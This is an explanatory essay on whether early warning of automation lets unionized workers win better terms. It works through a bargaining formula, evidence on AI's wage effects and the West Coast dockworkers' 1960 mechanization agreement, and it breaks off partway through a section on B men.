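# Does early warning of automation let workers bargain for better terms?

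## The claim that early warning helps workers bargain

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software. Workers who belong to a union can negotiate over whether their employer may bring in the technology, how quickly, and what the people it displaces will receive. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, collected examples of such terms from American contracts going back to the 1940s, some of which let a union block a new technology.

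Workers occasionally negotiate before the machine arrives. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers agreed to let shipping companies mechanize cargo handling freely. In return, according to Time's *The Automation Jobless*, they received a guarantee of existing jobs, along with early retirement and death benefits. Agreements like this one lie behind the hopeful claim that workers who learn early that a technology threatens their jobs can trade their cooperation while the employer still needs it, and so get better terms than they would without warning.

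The claim reached a wide audience in the United States at the time. President Kennedy (1962) called the problem "as important as any we face" in *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*. The 19-member committee behind the report recommended, among other things, that management take responsibility for softening the effect of new technology on workers. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has since revived the question.

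### Three kinds of warning

Early warning means knowing in advance, from any source, that a technology is likely to remove jobs. Workers often foresee this themselves. Around 1960, airline pilots could see without an announcement that jets carried more passengers farther with the same crew, and they demanded that the third seat in the jet cockpit go to a qualified pilot.

A contract can also require the employer to tell the union. Kresge found that a right to notification is the most common clause giving unions a say over new technology. Hotel workers at Marriott, for example, won 165 days' notice. Finally, the law may require a warning, and a federal statute makes larger employers announce plant closings and mass layoffs 60 days ahead. "Advance notice" refers only to these formal announcements, which a contract or law requires a set time before a change or layoff.

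Forecasts may come years ahead and turn out wrong. Formal notice is much more reliable, but by the time it comes the employer has usually decided. *Local 2179, United Steelworkers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987), a ruling by the federal Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, concerned a barrel factory in New Orleans whose contract promised 90 days' written notice of a closure but left the final decision to the company. The company gave notice in November 1982 and closed the plant the following October, far more than 90 days later, but from January the company would discuss only the terms of the shutdown. The useful warning had come a year earlier, in a letter telling the union that the plants could not survive at their current wages. The New Orleans local rejected the cuts the company then proposed, and the company began looking for another site.

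Sometimes workers get only a few days' warning. The Supreme Court case *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964) arose after a California plant told its maintenance workers on July 27, 1959 that a contractor would take over their work on August 1. The company added in its letter that "negotiation of a new contract would be pointless".

### The terms of an automation bargain

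A small vocabulary recurs in these negotiations.

- Power to refuse is workers' ability to delay or block a machine, through contract rules, scarce skill or a strike. Each cockpit union had it around 1960, because a strike by any one of them usually grounded the airline.
- Work rules are contract terms or customs that fix crew sizes, loads, methods and who may do a task. A rule that eight people must unload a ship's hold keeps eight people there after a new hoist has made four enough.
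- Jurisdiction is a union's contractual claim that its members do a certain kind of work. A printers' union that has it over typesetting can object when a clerk sets type at a keyboard.
- A fall-back position is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. For an employer that might be a three-month strike, and for its workers three months without pay and then the machine anyway.
- A buyout is a payment in return for giving up a work rule or a job, such as a lump sum to every printer who agrees to leave.
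- Attrition means cutting jobs only as their holders retire, quit or die. A railroad practises it when it stops hiring for a post but dismisses nobody who holds one.
- A job guarantee is a promise that named workers will keep their employment; the union and the company might attach a list of 500 names to the contract.
- An income guarantee is a promise of a minimum amount of pay even when there is too little work. A docker who finds 20 hours of work in a week and still draws 35 hours' pay has one.
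- A royalty is a payment to workers or their fund for each unit the new method produces, for instance ten cents into a pension fund for every ton a mining machine cuts.
- Insiders are the workers a settlement protects, and newcomers are those who come later or whom it leaves out. Under a guarantee for everyone on the payroll in May, a worker who starts in June is a newcomer.

### The argument in five premises

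The claim that early warning improves workers' terms depends on five things being true together.

1. Foresight: workers see the change early, and accurately enough to know what to ask for.
2. Power to refuse: in the meantime the employer needs something that they can withhold.
3. A gain to share: earlier or smoother adoption is worth enough to the employer to pay for.
4. Enforceable terms: the two sides can write the promises down, and workers can enforce them until the displacement comes.
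5. Payment reaching those who lose: the money or protection goes to the people whose work disappears.

Threats to jobs can be hard to foresee. In the survey *Industrial Relations and Automation* (1962), Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, examined a celebrated 1959 agreement in which the meatpacker Armour put $500,000 into an "Automation Fund" and set up a joint committee to study displacement. The union had identified the wrong threat, and the agreement came after much of the damage. Automation had scarcely reached Armour's production lines, but the company was shutting obsolete plants. Immediately before the agreement, it had closed six and dismissed about 5,000 people. Divided among those workers, the whole fund would have come to $100 each.

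Killingsworth described two groups of workers, only one of which had the power to refuse. Tire makers were installing automatic curing presses that let one employee replace a dozen or more, and Killingsworth knew of no case where the union had seriously challenged the loss of jobs. Jobs in those plants were loosely defined, and management had always reshuffled duties with the seasons. On some overseas flights, small computers took over everything the navigator did. The navigators had their own union and could stop the planes, and they threatened to strike when their contract ran out. Nobody expected them to keep their jobs, but they got a generous severance settlement without a strike.

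The third premise concerns the value of the workers' agreement to the employer, which can be far smaller than the value of the machine. Workers are offering to avoid delay and unrest. If an employer can install a press tomorrow whatever the union thinks, it gains nothing by paying for consent, however much the press saves. The employer also may not keep the savings. Clark Kerr, a labor economist and president of the University of California, told Time that the public gains from new technology through better products and lower prices and ought to share the costs. Where competition quickly passes the savings on to customers, the employer may have little left for a union to bargain over.

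Fibreboard is an example of how enforcement can fail. The union's contract expired on July 31, 1959, and the jobs ended the same day. A promise that ends with the contract doesn't protect workers from a machine that arrives later, so either the promise must outlast the contract or the union must be strong enough to win it again each time. The dockworkers' guarantee covered present jobs, so it helped the men who held them in 1960 but not anyone who might have been hired in 1970.

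### What employers have to negotiate

The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private-sector employers in the United States, requires an employer whose workers have a union to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", though neither side has to concede anything. How much this helps workers facing automation depends on whether the employer must bargain over the decision itself or only over its effects, a distinction Gradl (1982) explained in *Job Security, Managerial Prerogatives, and First National Maintenance*. Decision bargaining takes place before management carries out a change, while the choice is at least in theory still open. Effects bargaining treats the change as settled and covers what follows from it, such as severance pay, seniority, pensions and the right to transfer. In *Fibreboard*, the Supreme Court required decision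 bargaining because the company had replaced its own employees with a contractor's to do the same work in the same plant, had invested no capital, and wanted to cut labor costs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning firm stopped serving a nursing home over a disputed fee and dismissed about 35 people on three days' notice. The Court ruled that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. Employers still had to bargain over the effects, as Kohler noted in *Distinctions Without Differences*.

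In a footnote, the 1981 opinion left open whether employers must bargain over automation. Replacing workers with a machine that does the same work for less resembles Fibreboard's use of a contractor, but it also requires capital, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote in 1964 that investment in labor-saving machinery was the sort of decision that should stay with management. In 1984 members of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, proposed asking whether a decision "turns upon labor costs", and the Fifth Circuit accepted that test for the New Orleans closure. The Board has since revised the test for relocations. Lower courts had already split on automation when Gradl wrote.

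The classification matters mainly because it determines what a union may do. If bargaining over a subject is mandatory, the union can insist on its demand until talks deadlock, and then strike over it. Otherwise, the employer may decline to discuss it. Without another source of power, bargaining seems to change little, since the employer can go ahead once talks have run their course. Gradl cited a 1970 survey in which 34 of 46 management lawyers said that bargaining had not altered or stopped a decision to subcontract. These lawyers worked for employers and were talking about contractors, not machines, but one of them called the process "a charade". Penalties for refusing to bargain are limited too. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) covers a February ruling in which the Board declined to make employers compensate workers for unlawfully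 refusing to bargain while they contest a union's election win.

### Better than what?

Suppose a union learns in advance that its members' jobs will be automated and signs an agreement that gives them severance pay when they leave. Whether the warning helped them depends on what would have happened without it.

A National Academies report concluded that displaced workers who had several months' notice spent less time unemployed than those who had none. This benefit probably comes from having time to look for another job, which people can do without a union or any negotiation. It therefore can't be counted as evidence for the five-premise argument.

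Comparing unionized workers with those who had no union helps show whether knowledge or organization won better terms. Killingsworth observed that automation had spread furthest in industries with few barriers to reassigning duties and in operations where collective bargaining was rare, such as data processing. If clerks in those offices foresaw automation as clearly as the navigators did, then the navigators got severance because they could threaten to strike, and foresight only helped them decide when to make the threat.

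Holding out longer is the hardest alternative to judge, because in most cases nobody tried it. The navigators could have gained little from it except a bigger check, since the computer took over all their duties. The flight engineers still had some tasks on the jets, and several airlines tried to satisfy both unions by putting a fourth person in the cockpit. Resistance kept the engineers in the cockpit for a while, but it also led to a dispute that shut down most of the major airlines in 1961 and was still in mediation at the end of that year. A settlement can be better than both of the other alternatives and still be worse than what workers would have won by refusing for another two years.

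The cases also have a selection problem. The West Coast dockworkers, the New York typesetters and the railroad firemen are well known because someone struck a bargain or fought over one for years, and no such record exists for the tire presses. Around the start of 1961, Time listed the dock agreement and joint committees at Armour and Kaiser Steel, but reported that many authorities thought such efforts "far too few". A Labor Department study that the Supreme Court cited in Fibreboard found some limit on subcontracting in only 378 of 1,687 union contracts. Recent counts measure something narrower. In the survey behind Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 percent of union members reported a contract provision on those subjects, but such provisions cover monitoring and management software, not job loss.

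The famous cases overrepresent workers who had something to withhold, so they probably make warning look more useful than it is. Workers who saw the machine coming, could not delay it and left one by one are mostly missing from the record. Some quiet successes also got little attention, such as the navigators' settlement, which came without a strike and takes up a few sentences in Killingsworth's article.

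## What workers can sell before a machine arrives

By paying severance to their navigators, the airlines got the computers sooner and without a strike. Many automation bargains work this way. Workers have some means of delaying a machine, and their union agrees not to use it in return for payment. Simple algebra gives the price of that agreement and helps explain why a warning sometimes lowers that price.

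### The price of earlier adoption

Suppose an employer wants to install a machine now and the union can delay it for some years. The price of the union's consent depends on five quantities.

- T is the number of years for which the workers could keep the machine out if there were no agreement.
- s is what the employer saves in each year that the machine runs, after paying for the machine.
- d is what the workers together lose in each of those years, mainly the wages of the lost jobs minus whatever they could earn elsewhere.
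- b is the union's bargaining share, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of the joint gain it captures.
- r is the annual interest rate.

If talks fail, the machine arrives after T years anyway, so a settlement changes only the years before that. Money received later is worth less than money today, so at interest rate r, one dollar a year for T years has a present value of A(T) = (1 − e^(−rT))/r dollars. At 5 percent interest, one dollar a year for five years is worth $4.42 today.

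Immediate adoption is therefore worth A(T) × s to the employer and costs the workers A(T) × d. The union should refuse any payment below the second figure, and the employer any payment above the first. When s is larger than d there is a gain of A(T) × (s − d) to divide. Economists usually divide it with the Nash bargain, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which each side gets the value of its fall-back position plus a fixed share of the joint gain. Card, Devicienti and Maida (2013), in *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages*, use the same rule to model pay in Italian firms. Here it gives

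payment = A(T) × [d + b(s − d)].

Suppose a company would save $10 million a year by replacing 200 workers, who would together lose $4 million a year. Suppose also that the two sides split the $6 million net gain equally, so b is 0.5, and that the interest rate is 5 percent. The term in brackets is then 4 + 0.5 × 6, or $7 million for each year of delay.

| Delay the workers can impose (T) | A(T) | Payment ($ million) |
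|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 1.90 | 13.3 |
| 5 years | 4.42 | 31.0 |
| 10 years | 7.87 | 55.1 |

With five years of delay to sell, the workers get about $31 million, or $155,000 each. About $17.7 million of that replaces their losses and $13.3 million is their half of the gain. The 60-day row is the position of workers whose only protection is the federal notice law. They can sell two months, which comes to less than $6,000 each. (Notice may also help them find other work, but no employer pays for that.)

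The payment depends less on the union's bargaining skill than on the length of the delay. Raising b from 0 to 1 would increase the five-year payment from $17.7 million to $44.2 million, a factor of about 2.5, while lengthening the delay from 60 days to five years multiplies the payment by 27.

The payment also depends on how much of the saving the employer keeps. If competition soon forced the company to pass half of it on to customers, s would fall to 5 and the payment to about $20 million. If the company could keep only $3 million a year, the workers' losses would exceed what it could gain by hurrying, so no price would suit both sides and the company would do better to wait.

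### The employer hears the warning too

Warning raises the payment only if it lengthens the delay workers can impose, because warning itself does not appear in the formula. A union that expects a machine in five years can write a crew-size rule into the next contract, build up a strike fund, or time the contract to expire just as the machine is ready.

The employer can also use those years to prepare, and may train supervisors to do the work or put its next plant somewhere else. If this cuts T from five years to two, the payment in the example falls from $31 million to about $13 million. The New York Daily News, for instance, eventually printed without its typesetters. Card and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence from the Veneto region of Italy, where firms began moving production to Eastern Europe in the 1990s and won wage concessions by threatening to send new investment abroad. A union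 whose power to refuse is weakening in this way should sell early, while one with a hard-to-replace skill and a durable contract has less reason to rush.

Neither side knows how long the union can hold out (T), and a disagreement about it can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Suppose the union believes it can hold out for six years and the company expects it to last two. The union won't accept less than $20.7 million, its members' losses over six years. The company won't pay more than $19 million, its savings over two. They end up in a strike, even though the machine would save the company $6 million a year more than it costs the workers. Better information about the technology does not fix this, because they disagree about who would give in first.

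### Letting jobs empty by themselves

Warning also makes a settlement cheaper because it leaves time for attrition. If 5 percent of the remaining workers leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, 77 of every 100 jobs are still filled after five years and 60 after ten. By then the employer has cut about 40 percent of the jobs without dismissing anyone. With 60 days' warning, attrition would cut fewer than 1 percent.

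At $100,000 of severance per worker, settling would cost the employer $10 million for all 100 workers today, or $6 million for the 60 who remain after ten years. The two sides can divide the difference, for instance by having the employer pay more to each person who stays. This part of the argument doesn't require workers to have any power to refuse, since an employer can plan for attrition on its own. But the employer must want to avoid dismissals, because of a contract, a likely strike or its reputation.

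The arithmetic does not include the newcomers who would have filled those 40 jobs. They get nothing, and the people who quit early generally get nothing either.

The attrition rate may itself fall when a machine threatens a whole occupation and not only one plant, because workers who see few openings elsewhere have a reason to stay. So do workers with a job guarantee. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared American occupations by the share of their tasks that language models could perform or speed up. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the annual rate at which workers left their employers fell 3.0 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations (the 90th percentile) than in barely exposed ones (the 10th). That is 18.6 percent of the earlier average, and nearly all of the drop came from fewer moves to other jobs. If the 5 percent rate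 in the example fell in the same proportion, about 34 jobs out of 100 would become vacant in ten years, instead of 40.

### Why employers may not install the machine

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides keep their word. If they can't make a binding agreement, the employer has reason to fear what economists call hold-up, in which it buys equipment it can't resell and the union then demands a share of the returns as though the equipment had been free.

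A machine might cost $6 million a year to finance and bring in $10 million a year before that cost, for a true gain of $4 million. Once the company has installed it, the financing cost is unavoidable, so a union with a share of one half can bargain for half of the full $10 million. That leaves the company $5 million to cover a $6 million cost. A company that foresees this won't buy the machine, and the union gets nothing. The model of Card and colleagues implies that an investment must return 1 + b(1 − δ)/(1 − b) times its cost, where b is the union's share and δ is the fraction of the equipment's cost that the company could recover by selling it. With equal shares and no resale value, the investment must return twice its cost.

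Grout's *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984) proved the general result that, without binding contracts, a union with any power reduces investment. Beyond a critical level, more power leaves the union worse off, because it gets a larger share of a shrinking business.

Early bargaining can solve this problem. If the two sides agree on both the machine and the pay before the company orders anything, the company can still avoid the financing cost, and they divide the true gain, $2 million each in the example. So besides delay, a union can offer a credible promise not to ask for more later. Long contracts make that promise easier to believe, according to IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital*.

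The evidence on whether hold-up matters in practice is mixed. IZA World of Labor's review reports that unions reduce research spending in the United States but finds no such effect in other countries. In the Veneto records, Card and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in the surplus per worker raised pay by about 0.4 percent. Firms seemed to deduct the full cost of capital, around 10 percent a year, before sharing any surplus with workers. This suggests little hold-up, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out some.

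German data on robots are closer to the case of automation. German workers can elect a works council, which can veto dismissals unless a labor court overrules it but has no mandate to bargain over wages. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, followed workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 and compared them with similar workers at other plants, separately for plants with and without a council. Robots raised the retention of existing blue-collar workers by about 4 percentage points, but only where there was a council. Workers who were older or did routine manual tasks also had about 3.5 percent higher wages under a council, mostly because it prevented wage cuts.

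Councils did not hinder adoption. Plants with them bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The gap in training between plants with and without councils widened from about 5 to 15 percentage points around the time of installation. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that employers who must bear part of the cost of displacement skip machines that replace many workers for a small gain. In the formula, s is smaller than d for those machines.

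Where workers were hard to replace, councils gave no extra protection, because plants without councils kept their workers too. Legal rights and scarce skills seem to protect workers in the same way, so workers who already have one gain little from the other. Larger plants are much more likely to have councils, and although the comparison accounted for many differences between plants, others could still have affected the result.

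### Which unions resist

A union may also refuse to sell. Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-saving Innovation*, model when refusal is rational. The union first decides whether it favors an innovation, then wages are either fixed or open to bargaining, and finally firms choose their output and employment.

Whether a labor-saving machine leaves an employer needing more or fewer workers depends mostly on the elasticity of labor demand, which is how strongly employers respond to cheaper labor. A machine that lets each worker produce 1 percent more cuts the labor cost of each unit by about 1 percent. The employer then needs more workers if it wants over 1 percent more work done, and fewer if the increase is smaller. At a single firm, cheaper production can win sales from rivals. A union that covers a whole industry can't count on this, because the rivals adopt the machine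 too. Of eight industry-level estimates that Dowrick and Spencer cite, six were below 0.5, meaning a 1 percent fall in labor cost led to less than half a percent more labor.

They concluded that resistance is most likely from industry-wide or craft unions facing few competing firms, and from unions that care much more about jobs than pay. Lommerud, Meland and Straume found similar conditions in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, using a model of two firms in different countries, and found that freer trade typically increases the opposition. Most unions don't seem to be in that position. In a 1984 survey of 775 British plants, managers or others described 6 percent of union representatives as strongly resistant to technical change, 27 percent as slightly resistant, and the remaining two-thirds as in favor.

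The model's most debatable assumption is that pay talks come after the decision to innovate. Dowrick and Spencer order events this way because they think firms and unions often can't commit credibly to future wages. A union that expects to lose jobs must then guess whether it will win a raise afterwards. If it could sign for the raise first, it would have less need to resist, and early warning combined with an enforceable contract would matter most in this situation.

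Two American cases between 1950 and 1975, described in Parker's *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (2022), partly test Dowrick and Spencer's theory. The craft union fought automation militantly, as they would predict. The industrial union, which covered many occupations, cautiously accepted it, which fits their theory less well. Parker attributes the difference to the range of occupations within each union. Plausibly, most members of a mixed union keep their jobs and can share the gains, whereas a machine aimed at a single craft threatens nearly every voting member. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that d depends on who belongs to the union as well as on the machine.

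### Taking higher pay while the old plant runs

Workers who foresee the end of their industry may prefer cash now to any promise about the future. Lawrence and Lawrence (1985), in *Manufacturing Wage Dispersion*, called this an end game. In their model, one union sets the wage for a whole industry, firms compete, and equipment lasts for decades and has no use elsewhere. Then demand drops permanently, and no firm wants to build another plant, however low the wage.

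Before the drop, high wages would have led firms to build fewer plants or equip new ones to use less labor. Afterwards there is no investment left to discourage, so the union can raise pay until the existing plants barely cover their running costs, taking money that would otherwise have gone to the owners. Once plants begin to close, high wages lead to job losses again and the union has to lower its demands.

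Between 1970 and 1980 the American steel industry's capacity didn't grow and employment stayed between about 550,000 and 630,000, yet steelworkers' hourly wages rose 27 percent relative to other manufacturing wages. From 1982 to 1984, as plants closed, they fell 12 percent. A contract signed in March 1983 immediately cut compensation by 9 percent and provided for restoring it over the life of the contract. By 1984 steel employment was 38 percent below its 1981 level.

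Others attributed the raises to management's fear of strikes, which led it in 1974 to grant a generous contract in return for a promise not to strike. Lawrence and Lawrence thought the industry's economics explained the raises better than its stated reasons did. The two accounts are compatible. The union sold labor peace in the 1974 contract, and the owners may have paid so much for it because they had little new investment to threaten the union with. A comparison of 57 manufacturing industries also fits the economic explanation. The ten with the largest wage increases in the 1970s had about twice as much capital per worker as the rest, and their output grew more slowly.

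Unlike an employer in a steel slump, an employer that can automate can replace its workers with a machine, and a raise makes the machine more attractive. Taking cash early therefore pays only when the employer can't speed up automation. In the earlier example, suppose the union wins a raise of $1 million a year for jobs that the machine would eliminate. The employer's saving rises to $11 million a year and the workers' loss to $5 million, so five years of delay would sell for about $35 million instead of $31 million. But if the raise makes the company work harder at getting around the union and shortens the delay by a year, the payment falls to $29 million.

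### When the threat alone lowers pay

The payment formula gives workers a fallback that hurts the employer. A worker bargaining alone often has no such fallback, and then the prospect of a machine strengthens the employer. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built a model of the American economy around this idea. At the start of each quarter, an employer with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the employer installs the machine. Otherwise it advertises for a worker, and the two set the wage by Nash bargaining with equal weights.

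An unfilled job is worth more to an employer who may be able to automate it later. This improves the employer's fall-back position in every wage negotiation, including the many that never lead to buying a machine. The effect is strongest in booms, when hiring is difficult and automation looks most attractive, so wages rise less than they otherwise would.

Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data for 1985 to 2018. They compared swings in the number of vacancies per unemployed worker with swings in real wages, and found that the ratio of the first to the second would be 36 percent smaller without the threat of automation. This figure describes swings over the business cycle, so it does not mean that the threat cut wages by 36 percent. Their industry data support the mechanism more directly. As computing equipment became cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to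 automation, even after accounting for union membership.

The model doesn't include unions. Arnoud's *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (2019) examines them, using an American household survey and an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowered wages even where employers had not adopted the technology, and the effect was larger in labor markets with more union members. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that organizing helps workers turn a warning into better terms. Union members may have had more pay to lose, or they may have given up raises in return for keeping their jobs, and wage data alone can't show which explanation is right.

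Early evidence on AI shows a similar pattern. Azar and colleagues, studying knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and professional services, found that median hourly wages in highly exposed occupations had fallen 4.9 percent by 2025 relative to barely exposed ones. Advertised wages had fallen 8.7 percent by 2026. They detected no change in employment. Wages fell most in junior positions, by about 7.5 percent, and showed no clear decline in senior ones. Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to leave over low pay, which lets employers pay them less without losing them. Weaker demand for the work could also explain the lower wages, but it would probably have reduced employment too.

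According to economists at the investment firm Apollo, real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure (Axios, *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, 2026). Daniel Keum, a professor at Columbia Business School, gave Quartz (2026) the example of a junior law firm associate who could once ask for 20 percent of billable hours but now bills more and takes 10 percent, because "if you demand anything more, there's AI."

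A union that offers a pay cut to keep a machine out may get less protection than it expects. Lower pay might save jobs because it reduces what a firm saves by automating. But in the theoretical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), falling wages do not stop firms from automating too much. This happens because the workers they dismiss were also customers, and each firm bears only a fraction of the resulting loss of sales. Workers who keep their jobs at lower pay also spend less.

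## How West Coast dockworkers sold their work rules in advance

In the late 1950s, the dockworkers of California, Oregon and Washington had more to bargain with than most workers who see automation coming. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), represented dockworkers at nearly every port on the coast, and its work rules set how many men unloaded a ship and how much they could hoist at once. Shipping lines were starting to try containers, large metal boxes that a crane can move from a ship straight onto a truck or railcar. Before containers had changed the work much, the union sold most of its rules for $29 million, which employers paid between 1959 and 1966.

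### The rules and the decision to sell them

The work rules grew out of a 1934 coastwide dock strike, which led to a general strike in San Francisco and ended in arbitration by a federal board. *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (Weir 2012) describes the system that followed. Weir, a labor writer who had worked on the San Francisco docks, wrote the chapter around 1983 and was hostile to the later bargain. Each port had a single hiring hall, and the members elected its dispatchers every year. A boss who wanted to fire one man had to fire his whole gang, and the hall would send the same gang back the next day. The hall gave jobs first to whoever had worked least, according to FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, and no employer could hire full-time workers of its own.

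Another rule, in force since 1937, limited sling loads to 2,100 pounds. Each hatch had eight men in the hold, and according to Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, four of them would drink coffee and play cards while the other four worked. When goods arrived stacked on a pallet, dockworkers had to unstack them onto the pier and restack them before they went aboard.

The dockworkers enforced these rules by stopping work. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reported about 1,300 local stoppages and more than 300 days of coastwide strikes from 1934 to 1948. After another long strike in 1948, the two sides agreed to send unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. The employers also accepted Harry Bridges, the union's left-wing president, as someone they could bargain with, and in 1949 they merged their organizations into the Pacific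 Maritime Association. So when the two sides later traded work rules for money, they already had an arbitrator who could hold both to the terms.

Since the early 1950s, employers had been offering to share the gains from mechanization, and they complained that the union's rules gave them the highest dock costs in the country. The union also had reasons to negotiate. Trucks and railroads were taking cargo that used to travel along the coast by sea, and Keesling reports that union leaders feared the government would impose worse terms if they refused all change. A 1957 union study concluded that the union could probably negotiate strong protection in exchange for full use of labor-saving machinery. It called for a ban on speed-up, a shorter day at the same pay, better pensions and guaranteed weekly earnings if the machines reduced the work, among other protections. That year the leadership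 informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in their rules.

Some members objected to the idea that they owned the rules and could sell them. Eric Hoffer, a well-known writer who worked as a longshoreman in San Francisco, argued that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier generation had handed down.

A few dockworkers had already seen what the new methods did. Matson, the largest shipping line on the coast, tried them first in Hawaii, and a man from the port of Hilo told Weir that he lost his work there in 1958 and got $850 to move his family to the mainland. When they spoke about 17 years later, the port had gone from 370 longshoremen to 35. He recalled that Bridges flew over for a meeting, where members asked for the right to unpack containers wherever they went, "even if it's to a supermarket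 uptown", and Bridges told them it wouldn't work like that. This is one man's recollection, but the ILWU struck over much the same demand in 1971.

### From a deposit to a price

West Coast dockworkers sold their work rules in two steps. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966), a three-year contract signed in August 1959 let employers bring in labor-saving devices. In return, employers paid $1.5 million into a fund during the first year and promised to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from attrition. The contract did not change gang sizes. The $1.5 million was in effect a down payment, since the two sides gave themselves up to a year to decide how to distribute it and what should follow.

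In April 1960 union delegates voted to use the fund to keep the earnings of fully registered men at 35 hours' pay a week. They estimated that this would take another $3 million in the second year. When talks opened in May, the employers offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for a free hand over methods and machinery. The union liked the principle, but the two sides did not agree on what the employers were buying and how much it was worth until October 18. The final figure was $5 million a year, which was more than the delegates had planned to ask for and also covered load limits and gang sizes.

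### What the 1960 agreement exchanged

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers much more control over the work.

- Load limits: the 2,100-pound limit survived only where the cargo, the number of men and the method were the same as when the two sides had first negotiated it. Elsewhere the employer set the load, within "safe and practical limits".
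- Double handling: loaded pallets could now go straight from truck to ship, or from ship to truck. If an employer wanted goods sorted or stacked on the dock, longshoremen still had to do it, so the union gave up the unnecessary work and kept its jurisdiction over the rest.
- Gang sizes: the minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four. The employer had to add two men when a gang unloaded cargo by hand and four when it loaded by hand.
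- New methods: the employer had to discuss crew sizes with the union. If they disagreed, the employer's number took effect at once, and the dispute went through the grievance procedure, with an arbitrator at the end of it.

The union's biggest concession was probably giving employers the right to set crews pending arbitration. Under the old system a disagreement tended to stop work on the ship, which cost the employer money. Now the men had to keep working as directed until the dispute was settled, so the employer no longer lost money from delay. In terms of the payment formula, the union had sold nearly all of its T. The men could still stand by over a genuine danger, but the union pledged that health and safety would "not be used as a gimmick". The union could also complain about speed-up, but the agreement defined this as an onerous workload on the individual, which excluded extra output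 from machines or better organization.

In return the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already in the fund, which brought the total to $29 million. About $3 million of each year's payment went to retirement, death and disability benefits and $2 million to the wage guarantee. The employers also promised not to lay anyone off because of automation.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) lists the benefits. A man who retired could draw $220 a month for 36 months, or take up to $7,920 at once, on top of a regular pension of about $100 a month. If work ran short, the two sides could require older men to retire early on $320 a month until they reached 65. If a man died, his family could receive up to $5,000. The wage guarantee applied when hours fell below 35 a week.

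These promises covered only men who were already fully registered in 1960, the group with first claim on jobs. The guarantee applied when new methods reduced the work, but not when trade slumped. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion, so the employers bore no risk beyond their $5 million a year. If a port stopped work in breach of the agreement, or a local refused to obey an arbitrator, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day the stoppage or refusal lasted, roughly one day's share of the annual payment.

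The deduction made the contract easier to enforce against the union than most no-strike promises, because the employers already held the money. The workers had less security. The employers' obligation to pay ended when the agreement expired on July 1, 1966, but they would keep their gains unless the union won each rule back.

Members approved the agreement by about two to one. Resistance was strongest in Los Angeles. According to Weir, employers broke the resistance there, with support from top union officials, by diverting ships to other California ports and trucking the cargo back. Longshoremen in those ports unloaded the ships without knowing about the fight.

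### The guarantee that never paid out

Over the next five and a half years, average hours never fell below 35 a week, so the wage guarantee paid nothing. According to Keesling's figures, which come from the employers' association, cargo grew from 19.9 million tons in 1960 to 31.2 million in 1966. Each ton took less labor, but total hours still rose from 23.8 million to 26.7 million. Weir credited much of the extra traffic to military shipments, which grew with the war in Vietnam.

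The guarantee fund had about $13 million in it when the contract ended. The union decided to distribute the money, and 8,726 longshoremen who had been fully registered in 1960 and were still active in 1966 received $1,223 each. That was about nine weeks' pay, at 35 hours a week and the new basic rate of $3.88 an hour. In effect, the men got back the premium on insurance they had not needed to use. Those who had died or retired in the meantime got no share, though most were covered by the retirement and death benefits.

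Employers benefited too. The economist Paul Hartman, whose 1969 book on the agreement Keesling summarizes, estimated that productivity was about 20 percent above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 percent above by 1964. Hartman attributed the gain mainly to the end of the restrictive rules and much less to new machines, so employers were already getting what they had paid for before containers arrived in any number. Keesling's own index shows smaller gains, of 15 percent by 1963 and 24 percent by 1964, but he warned that it did not account for changes in the type of cargo.

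A 1966 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, which Keesling cites, reported a net gain to employers of $120 million, while Carlsson gives savings of about $200 million for the whole contract. By these estimates, the $29 million fund was between a seventh and a fifth of the total gain to both sides. The men also won raises in these years, but it is hard to tell how much of those raises employers would have granted anyway.

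### B men, casuals and the loss of control

The agreement offered newer workers less. In 1959, as talks about the fund began, a joint union-employer committee started to recruit a second class of longshoremen, known as B men, alongside the fully registered A men. B men worked regularly and paid union dues but could not vote. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, described how they chose from the jobs the A men had left, usually the heaviest and dirtiest in the holds. In San Francisco they could attend union meetings if they sat in a separate section of the balcony.

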